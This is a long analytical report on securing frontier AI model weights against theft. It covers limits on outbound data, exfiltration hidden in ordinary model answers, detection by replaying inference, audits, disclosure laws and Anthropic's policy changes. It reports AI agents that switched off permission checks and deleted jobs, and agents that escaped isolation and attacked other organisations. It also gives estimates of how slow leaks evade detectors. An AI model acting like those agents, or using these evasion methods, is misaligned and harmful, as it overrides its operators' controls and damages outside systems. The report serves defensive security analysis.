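The larger compression factors probably overstate the danger for some current models. Brown and colleagues started from 16 bits per parameter, but developers often store weights in fewer bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fit in 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. Compressing that file to 1.15 bits per parameter would make it only about four times smaller.

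A developer should base its limit on outbound data on the compressed size of the weights, since a thief may compress them before sending them out. At about 93 megabits per second, an uncompressed terabyte would take a day to steal. If the thief can compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the limit has to be below 6 megabits per second for the theft to take at least a day.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. A cheaper idea was to hide a mark in the weights that records when and where each copy was running, which could help a developer trace a theft but would not prevent one. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

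### Why a busy service needs a high limit

A training cluster rarely needs to send data out, so a strict limit on its outbound traffic is fairly practical, but machines that serve customers have to send out every answer. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit that allows this traffic would also let an attacker send out the model in about a day, or in an hour and a half if the model is 16 times smaller. A limit of 10 megabits per second would block about nine-tenths of the answers.

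The developer can spread its traffic over several data centres. If ten centres each send a tenth of a terabyte a day, each needs just over 9 megabits per second on average, and an attacker who controls one centre needs ten days to take an uncompressed terabyte. An attacker who controls all ten can finish in one day by taking a different tenth from each. The estimates of text volume and model size are also uncertain. One commenter on the post suggested 1–10 terabytes of text per data centre per day and models of 1–10 terabytes.

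An attacker who used the whole outbound data limit would have to stop the service from answering customers, and somebody would notice. The amount an attacker can take quietly therefore depends more on the spare capacity the developer leaves for busy periods than on the total limit. If normal traffic is a terabyte a day and the limit is 20% higher, quietly sending out a terabyte of uncompressed weights takes about five days.

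Developers can lower the limit by compressing the model's answers before they leave the secure area. A language model can predict most of an ordinary answer, so a second copy outside the area can rebuild the text from a much shorter message. In tests on real chatbot conversations, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and to 9% with versions of the model trained for particular subjects. They estimate that this extends the minimum time for a theft from one day to between five and ten days. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, a ten-day theft would take two and a half days.

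### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. An accomplice with ordinary accounts would collect the answers and reassemble the weights. A limit on outbound data cannot distinguish this traffic from legitimate use.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long a thief would need to steal a 3.6-terabyte model by hiding its weights in the model's text output. They assumed the thief had up to 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and could use a tenth of that text for hidden data. On these assumptions, stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 6,000 days. Compressing the weights 32 times, which the researchers consider extreme, would reduce this to about 190 days. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, that compression raises the thief's chance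 of success from about 0.2% to 83%.

That result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, which the researchers chose without much evidence. With a 1% chance each day, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. The type of service also matters, since the compressed theft would take less than four days if every user also received one image a day.

Developers can look for data hidden in a model's answers by checking how the model chose its words. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, question and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every answer with its seed and repeating a random sample on a separate,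 trusted server. The server can check a whole answer at once, which is faster than writing it.

The two answers do not always match, even without an attack, because small rounding differences between machines can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. A thief can hide data only by imitating these mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that on one model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry stolen data. A theft that would have taken one day would then take more than 200 days, and the model might be out of date by the end.

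In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set this detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly every series of 250 normal answers and missed a simple attack completely. The test is a little harsh, because the earlier researchers had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers.

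The new test does combine it, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to about 1% as long as normal use does not change. It caught the simple attack on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It did worse against an attacker who knew the seed and changed only the closest choices. It caught almost none of these attacks within 250 answers on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

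The attacks that the test missed were very slow. The fastest, on a model where the test caught nothing, leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that produces 500 billion tokens a day would need around 530 days to leak a terabyte of uncompressed weights. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about 130 days, and a leak that slow could still be useful to a state. Both studies also used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

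Replaying answers works only if the attacker cannot alter the records, take over the trusted server or predict which answers the server will check. It also does not catch data that leaves the machine in other ways, such as through signals in the timing of responses. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both studies, but neither describes the method as already in use at the company.

### OpenAI's controls

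OpenAI's list of required controls for a High model includes many of those in Anthropic's report, usually in less detail. It covers several layers of defence, separation of networks and workloads, encryption, managed devices, checks on suppliers and prompt repair of known flaws. OpenAI also keeps the ability to reverse a change that causes problems. The table compares this list with Anthropic's ASL-3 report and OpenAI's later governance framework. None of the three lists every control.

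| Control | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Second person approves; permission expires | Strictly limited; "may require additional approvals" | Several people approve, for unreleased models |
| Employees' devices | Only approved programs run | Managed devices that meet a minimum standard | Not specified |
| Changes to code | Signatures and extra reviews for sensitive code | Several people approve changes to critical infrastructure | Not specified |
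| Outbound data | Preliminary speed limits | No specific limit | Restricted by default where models run |
| Encryption | Listed without detail | Listed without detail | In storage and in transit |

The most important difference between the two companies' controls in 2025 was that Anthropic had begun to limit the speed of outbound data, while OpenAI did not list such a limit. OpenAI's later restriction may block unapproved connections without limiting the speed of approved ones. If so, it would do little to stop weights from being smuggled out in answers to customers.

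In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection for the weights of its more capable models and introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. The protection includes new encryption, but OpenAI did not explain what it covers, so it is unclear whether the weights remain encrypted in use. The isolated environments and network limits address weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had exploited in July.

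### What the controls cost researchers

Developers have published little about how much these controls slow their work. Anthropic wrote that its new rules for code changes did not significantly reduce engineering speed, partly because Claude helped with the reviews. It gave no measurements and made no similar claim about the second approval or the outbound limits. A researcher who needs the weights at night has to find a colleague to approve the request, and a low outbound limit can delay any work that involves moving large files.

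OpenAI reported a more direct disruption from the stricter controls. In August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It did not say how many projects it paused or for how long. Part of the delay came from adding the controls after the work had started, so a developer that builds them earlier could avoid some of it.

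## How anyone can tell whether a standard is met

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their controls, but outsiders can't enter their systems to check that the controls work. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic itself evaluated whether its weights were "highly protected" against the attackers it listed. Everyone else has to judge from indirect evidence, some of which reveals very little about theft.

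### How much each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it can show about theft of weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own statement | Which controls the company believes it has | Whether they work, and which systems are exempt |
| Share of staff working on security | Whether the company takes security seriously | How good the defences are |
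| General security certificates | That an outsider found an orderly security programme | Whether it would stop a particular attacker |
| Penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the company | Whether those experts could reach the weights | Whether a better or more patient attacker could |
| An outside audit against the standard itself | Whether the controls exist, cover every copy and work | Little, if the auditor has full access and publishes the result |
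| A confirmed theft | That the protection failed | Whether the thief was one the standard should have stopped |

A developer's statement that it meets a standard is some evidence, because employees can contradict it and a company that lies may be taken to court. But a company can also be wrong about its own controls. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report on the computer security blog rud.is. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by their employers, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing prompted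 anyone to look. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

No weights were at risk in that case, but a control on weights could also fail without anyone noticing if, for example, one setting exempted a group of machines from both the limit on outbound data and the alerts.

Anthropic was also more confident about its deployment safeguards than about its security. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it believed its deployment measures made Claude robust to persistent misuse. In its discussion of security, it made no similar statement and listed work still to do, including fixing the exceptions to its controls, better tracking whether it fixed them on time, and bringing in outside testers more often.

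Staffing is easy to count. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and "security-adjacent" work, and reported 5.2%. At a company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 employees, and the share would fall below 5% if three of them left. A year earlier, Anthropic had given a figure of around 8%, but the company was growing quickly, so the number of security staff may still have risen while the share fell. The share also measures only effort, and a small team that keeps the weights in one well-guarded place may protect them better than a large team that has to watch copies everywhere.

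### What certificates and tests leave out

Anthropic's certificates include SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor states whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms the company has an organised way of finding and treating security risks. Anthropic also has ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI, and a cloud security certificate called CSA STAR Level 2.

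These certificates show that a company has a serious security programme, but they don't test whether it could stop a crime syndicate from stealing one particular file. The company also decides which systems the auditor examines, and an audit centred on customer data may barely cover the machines that train models. Anthropic's baseline ASL-2 standard already called for outside validation such as SOC 2, so the certificate can't show that the company meets ASL-3.

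Auditors usually check samples, which can miss rare failures, and a single failure may be enough for an attacker. Suppose a company grants 1,000 requests for access to the weights in a year, and 20 of them bypass the required second approval. An auditor who checks 25 requests at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 20.

Penetration tests measure protection more directly, because somebody tries to get in. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for testers who are well known in the industry and have done well in hacking competitions. If such testers reach the weights, the protection has clearly failed, but the result is less conclusive if they don't. Even if each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. The testers also work within a contract and a deadline. Most companies would not let them threaten an employee's family, and a criminal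 group can wait months for somebody to make a mistake.

Testing is most useful to outsiders when they learn the results. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to rud.is. These findings are much better evidence than a statement that tests take place, but they concern the monitoring of agents, which is only one part of protecting weights.

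An outside audit of ASL-3 itself would be better still. The standard required Anthropic to develop plans for such audits and to share the findings with its management. The audits were expected to include independent checks of the company's list of threats and of a sample of its controls in operation. The standard did not require Anthropic to finish an audit before declaring that it met ASL-3, or to publish one.

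By May 2025, outside auditors had examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic said they had made important suggestions. Anthropic did not name the auditors or say what they had suggested. An audit of the design shows whether the controls would be good enough if everyone followed them. The classifiers that were off for eleven months were well designed, and an auditor would have had to examine the contractors' traffic to find the fault.

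### The list Anthropic promised in 2023

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A thief who knows the exact limit on outbound data knows how slowly to copy the weights, and a list of unmonitored machines would show where to start. Contracts with cloud companies may also forbid disclosure. But a company could give the same reasons for hiding a weakness that is merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell why a detail was left out.

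In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic summarised its planned ASL-3 security and promised that, after RAND released its report on protecting model weights, it would publish a more comprehensive list of the measures it had implemented. RAND's report came out in May 2024, and in October critics complained that the list had never appeared.

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published descriptions of its planned ASL-3 controls under 17 headings. The controls included fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices, and a council of executives to oversee security. At least one critic welcomed the publication. However, Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place, but not which ones.

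The complaint is therefore mostly right. Anthropic has since described its main controls, but it has not published the comprehensive list of implemented measures it promised. Its 2025 report mentions decoy systems and office security but not the council or the sweeps, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic dropped those plans or just left them out of the report.

A complete list of controls would also go out of date quickly, and it wouldn't show how well the controls work. Anthropic could tell readers more by publishing how many exceptions to its controls are open, how long the oldest has been open, when outsiders last tested the defences, and whether they reached the weights. Publishing this information would carry little risk because it wouldn't show a thief where to attack.

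In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic reported that it had broken its own rules in four minor ways, including finishing a round of model tests three days late. It deserves credit for reporting them, but all four lapses concerned model testing. The company could establish them from its own records, whereas a gap in its defences may leave no record.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must describe its safeguards, say how effective it thinks they are, and disclose any noteworthy change from the previous report. This is an improvement on a single report at the launch of a standard, because readers can compare one version with the next.

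In the February report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. Several add detail to its 2025 account:

- Only devices that the company has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Technical rules stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area.
- People with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the sender has a valid password or token.

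Anthropic wrote that its limits on outbound data make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". In 2025 it had hoped these limits would eventually make it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed, a goal it had probably not reached. It also acknowledged that stopping states and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far. In the public version, it blacked out an entire appendix and part of its description of the rule requiring a second person's approval, for public safety reasons.

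The August report also lists ten main controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and, according to rud.is, did not indicate which six. Each of the six has some weakness or exception that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. These could be minor, such as a few old machines that still lack a control, or serious, such as a control that is absent where it matters most. Anthropic may have redacted more caveats than before because it found more problems, or because it wrote about them more frankly in the full version.

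Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others. It also thinks attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the attackers that ASL-3 excludes.

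One incident in the August report shows how a control can exist and still miss something. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so staff learned of the problem only from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such machines. If an agent had quietly copied a file instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert staff, although the limits on outbound data might still have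 caught it.

Anthropic rates the danger behind each of its four capability thresholds, so readers could see it raise its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, a change covered in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because Anthropic doesn't rate the risk of theft, readers can't tell whether it thinks theft has become more likely, though the reasons it gives suggest that it does.

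### Who has reviewed the reports

METR reviewed one section of the February report, on automated research, with access to material that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines they had discussed.

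This is the best sign so far that outside review of these reports can work, since the reviewer saw private evidence and disagreed in public. But the review covered only the reasoning about one kind of risk and did not test whether anyone could steal the weights. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using a fuller version than the public one, but the risk of sabotage by a model overlaps only partly with the risk of theft by a criminal group.

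Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the trust had not asked for one of the August report and says it should at least do so next time. Anthropic did have Claude review the report. According to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for this review. A model can read far more than a human reviewer and may well notice contradictions, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider because Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see, and was assessing that same model's risks in the report.

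Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review, public or private, if the trust requests one. Otherwise it needs one only if one of its models has reached the automated research threshold and the public report omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic says that none of its models has reached that threshold, so unless the trust requests a review, it can redact caveats on six security controls without showing them to an outside reviewer.

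Under the rules for such a review, reviewers would see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They could have no financial interest in the company. Unless the trust had asked for a private review, they would publish their view of the reasoning and the redactions, normally within 30 days. A reviewer could say, for example, that the six hidden caveats are minor, or that they undermine the claim to meet ASL-3, without revealing what they are. Anthropic could arrange such a review now for the two or three pages on weight security.

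Anthropic would have to choose the reviewer with care, because the policy asks for expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers according to their expertise, so it could give the security section to a specialist, but the policy doesn't require this.

About once a year, Anthropic also has to commission an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The checker could find that a Risk Report came out late, but does not assess whether the weights are safe.

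### OpenAI, Google and the scorecards

In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says that internal and external assessments validate its security controls. It mentions simulated attacks, scans for known flaws, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, and it has a programme for outsiders to report weaknesses. The framework gives no results from any of these.

Events in the following weeks showed how little such a list can establish. OpenAI wrote in the framework, published on 28 May, that it runs models in isolated environments with outbound connections restricted by default. About six weeks later, its agents got out through a shared service and attacked Hugging Face. Presumably the restriction existed and the certificates were valid, but an outsider could not have learned from either that there was a way around the restriction.

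Google's target is clearer than OpenAI's because it names a security level, SL2+. But Google has not specified which measures the level must include, so an outsider checking its compliance would not know what to look for.

Independent scorecards do not show whether a company meets a security standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading companies. The panel works mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so the index is useful for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed. But a company with poor security and a well-written framework could outscore one that has excellent security and discloses little. The assessments that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3 would be stronger evidence if they were based on inspections of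 the companies' defences, but the assessments are not public.

### What has gone wrong, and what was lost

News reports often describe very different events as security failures at AI companies. Most of the known cases from 2025 and 2026 did not involve the loss of weights.

In April 2026, the contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models could use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, when it was available only to selected organisations. According to rud.is, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took neither weights nor customer data. They were in effect unauthorised customers, so Anthropic could cut off their access. The case is still a warning about weights, because it began at a supplier and Anthropic took weeks to notice.

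Anthropic has accidentally leaked information and code, but neither leak let anyone run a model without the company. Details of Mythos became public through an operational failure before Anthropic meant to announce the model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In March 2026 Anthropic also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Leaked code can help an attacker find weaknesses, but it is more worrying that the company's checks didn't catch ordinary carelessness.

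Distillation does not take a model's weights. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) said that one case of illicit distillation involved its most capable class of models.

In another group of incidents, a developer's own models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three such cases, which happened because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's weights stayed where they were.

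So none of these incidents shows that ASL-3 failed to protect the weights, but the absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that ASL-3 works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is equally likely to be well protected, with a 2% chance of theft each year, or badly protected, with a 20% chance. A year without a theft raises the probability that it is well protected from 50% to only 55%. If the public hears about only half of all thefts, a year without a reported theft raises it to 52%. Five such years would raise it to 62%, and no AI company has faced the same attackers with the same defences for that long.

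There is good reason to think the public does not hear about every incident. The earliest of Anthropic's three test incidents took place in April 2026, and the company did not notice it for about three months. It began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. The letter argues that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught these incidents. Unlike the models in those tests, a thief would be trying to hide from Anthropic.

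Companies may also not disclose what they find. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. According to that report, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

### What the law adds

Voluntary policies let the developer decide what to reveal. Laws in California, the European Union and New York now require some disclosure about the security of weights. The laws differ most in who can check the disclosures and how they penalize false statements.

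| Law | Who can check | What the company must publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The attorney general can sue; no routine inspections | A safety framework, including how it secures unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
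| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | A safety framework, much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. That ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but it does cover a company's denial of serious gaps it knows about. So Anthropic would probably not have broken the law by saying that its classifiers were on if it had good reason to believe they were.

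SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company that promises to stop organised criminals can be sued if it plainly doesn't try, but it is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" protection. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. Companies have also separated their legal documents from their more ambitious policies, as OpenAI did with its governance framework and Anthropic did with its SB 53 compliance documents. The consequences of falsely claiming to meet ASL-3 are less clear, though SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

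California lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the reason and keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could eventually read the redacted parts.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that found a copy of its best model on a criminal group's server would not have to report it under that provision until someone was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

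The European rules are stronger on this point. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the removal of its weights, to the AI Office within five days, though the public may still not hear of it. The Code also asks each company to define which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of the document it keeps for this purpose. The summary lists measures against insider threats but does not define which insiders or outsiders OpenAI's security is meant to stop. If the full version defines them, European officials can find out which attackers OpenAI is trying to stop, but the public can't.

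The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the machines they run on. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to impose fines, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe. California's maximum of $1 million equals about ten minutes of that company's revenue, so a lawsuit there would hurt it mostly through publicity and the documents that came out in court.

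New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The new office it creates could develop the expertise to ask difficult questions about security, while California's attorney general would have to hire that expertise for each case.

Employees may be the most effective check. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. At least 200 people at Anthropic can read the complete Risk Reports, including the six redacted caveats, and could tell if those caveats contradicted what the company tells the public.

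None of these three laws requires a developer to hire an outside auditor to test how well it protects its weights. Illinois will require developers to undergo audits from 2028. The value of those audits will depend on what the auditors have to examine. An auditor who attacked the controls with current AI tools and traced every copy of the weights, including those at cloud companies, could answer questions that no published document can. Only confirming that a company follows its own framework would add little if the framework doesn't say which attackers the company should stop.

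## What developers do when the required security is out of reach

A developer that cannot protect a model as well as its framework requires can stop until the security is ready, go ahead on the grounds that other developers' models pose the same risk, or change the requirement. Anthropic changed its requirements in February 2026, before it had faced this choice with any model, and nine months later delayed a training run that its new policy probably allowed. OpenAI paused parts of its work in August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity.

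### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. If a model had reached a threshold that required ASL-4 security before Anthropic had built it, the company would have had to stop training or deploying that model.

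GovAI traces how the exception to Anthropic's promise to pause changed across versions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this into the exception for competitors without equivalent protections. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle, but adds that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

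Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's plan to require security at roughly RAND's SL4 of itself, as ASL-4, with a recommendation that the whole industry meet that level. Anthropic now promised to delay development only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It did not lower any existing protections, so the change affected only future models.

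Anthropic stopped promising to halt development of a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, but it did not rule out halting. In April it added that it might still pause in cases the policy does not cover. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would no longer stop in that situation.

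Later edits broadened the thresholds in some ways and narrowed them in others. In version 3.0, the novel weapons threshold required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May 2026 rewording lowered this to damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but it also narrowed the kind of help that counts.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build better security while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. A rule that minimises the risk from Anthropic's own models could then increase the total risk.

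When a careful developer pauses, it immediately reduces the risk because thieves have one fewer target. Total risk rises only if the pause changes what happens elsewhere, for example by giving a careless company the lead. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on a prediction about its competitors. Anthropic admitted that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

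Anthropic blamed the change in its policy's structure on unclear test results, requirements that one company could hardly meet alone, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

GovAI reports, as a further reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, since an admission could have forced it into very expensive security or a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive by making an admission less burdensome, though an admission also achieves less.

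A long pause would be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. These facts support the claim that it is hard for a developer to pause alone, but they also give Anthropic a financial reason to believe it, so outsiders should ask for more evidence than the company's own prediction.

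The argument is weaker against measures short of a full pause. A developer that kept a model on an isolated network, as Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed, could still use it for some safety research but would give up the income from selling it.

### What RAND's judgement supports

Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is not yet possible. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a much weaker reason to withdraw a promise at roughly SL4, the level Anthropic recommends for the industry, because RAND did not call SL4 impossible.

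Anthropic admitted in its 2026 Risk Reports that it could not yet stop states that target it, which is better evidence. The admission establishes that Anthropic did not have SL4, but it leaves open how close Anthropic could have come by spending more or starting earlier, because the new policy no longer required it to reach SL4 by any date.

### What the critics dispute

Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first reacted negatively to the rewrite and then became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic:

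- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise and explain why.

They preferred the last. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they considered the loss smaller than other critics did.

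They still thought something was lost, because a company that stops selling a product it cannot guard sends a costly signal that might persuade a government to act. A company that reports that the risk is too high but carries on will not have the same effect. They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve models above a certain capability. This is a strong criticism, because the collective-action argument explains why a company might not stop, but not why it could not promise a minimum security budget.

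A harsher critic, thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, which makes it harder for other developers and governments to trust the next promise. In a second post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account anything less is not enough. The post also cites another commentator, Peter Wildeford, whose view is that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations, at least while it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

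In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement with about ninety signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart. According to Monitor.hr's *Čeka se da Claude sam sebi postane šef*, the statement accused Anthropic of quietly removing its own safety limits while it called on the industry to slow down. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it at length, but the charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss.

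GovAI also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would set security requirements for weights, penalize false statements and allow risky models to be blocked, according to The Decoder. If enacted, the law would remove Anthropic's main reason for not committing itself, since its competitors would face the same security requirements.

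### Promises that depend on competitors

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model at the automated research threshold, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models |
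| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does | Strong evidence about every one of them |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Strong evidence about that competitor's protections and their cost |

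None of these promises to delay applies when several developers are at a similar stage and at least one of them is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic described this same situation when it explained why it was rewriting the policy.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong protections, which the company could lower if other developers did not match them. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic starts with weaker protections and raises them if it has a clear lead or if other developers have raised theirs.

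This matters if other developers adopt the same approach. Suppose two companies are each willing to pay for SL4, but only if the other does. If both start at SL4, neither has a reason to leave it, but if both start at ASL-3, each waits for the other even though both would prefer SL4. The old arrangement did not need anyone to go first, though one careless company would have released both from their promises.

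### The security goals in Anthropic's roadmap

In place of binding requirements, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious only because it cannot reach it.

Two of the goals directly concern theft. The first is "moonshot R&D for security", Anthropic's term for research projects on unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. In February, Anthropic described the roadmap goal as launching such projects, while its policy says that it will fund and complete them at the automated research threshold. A company can launch and complete these projects without protecting its weights any better if the research fails, so meeting the goal would be evidence of effort more than of security.

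The second goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to have AI systems search central logs of its AI development. The monitoring gaps Anthropic reported in August show that it had not reached this goal by then.

The clearest success was the internal system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic judged it by comparing its findings with those from bounties the company had run between April and September 2026. The system makes misuse through the service harder but does nothing to prevent theft of the weights. It is unclear whether the moonshot projects have produced anything useful against a state attacker.

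### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

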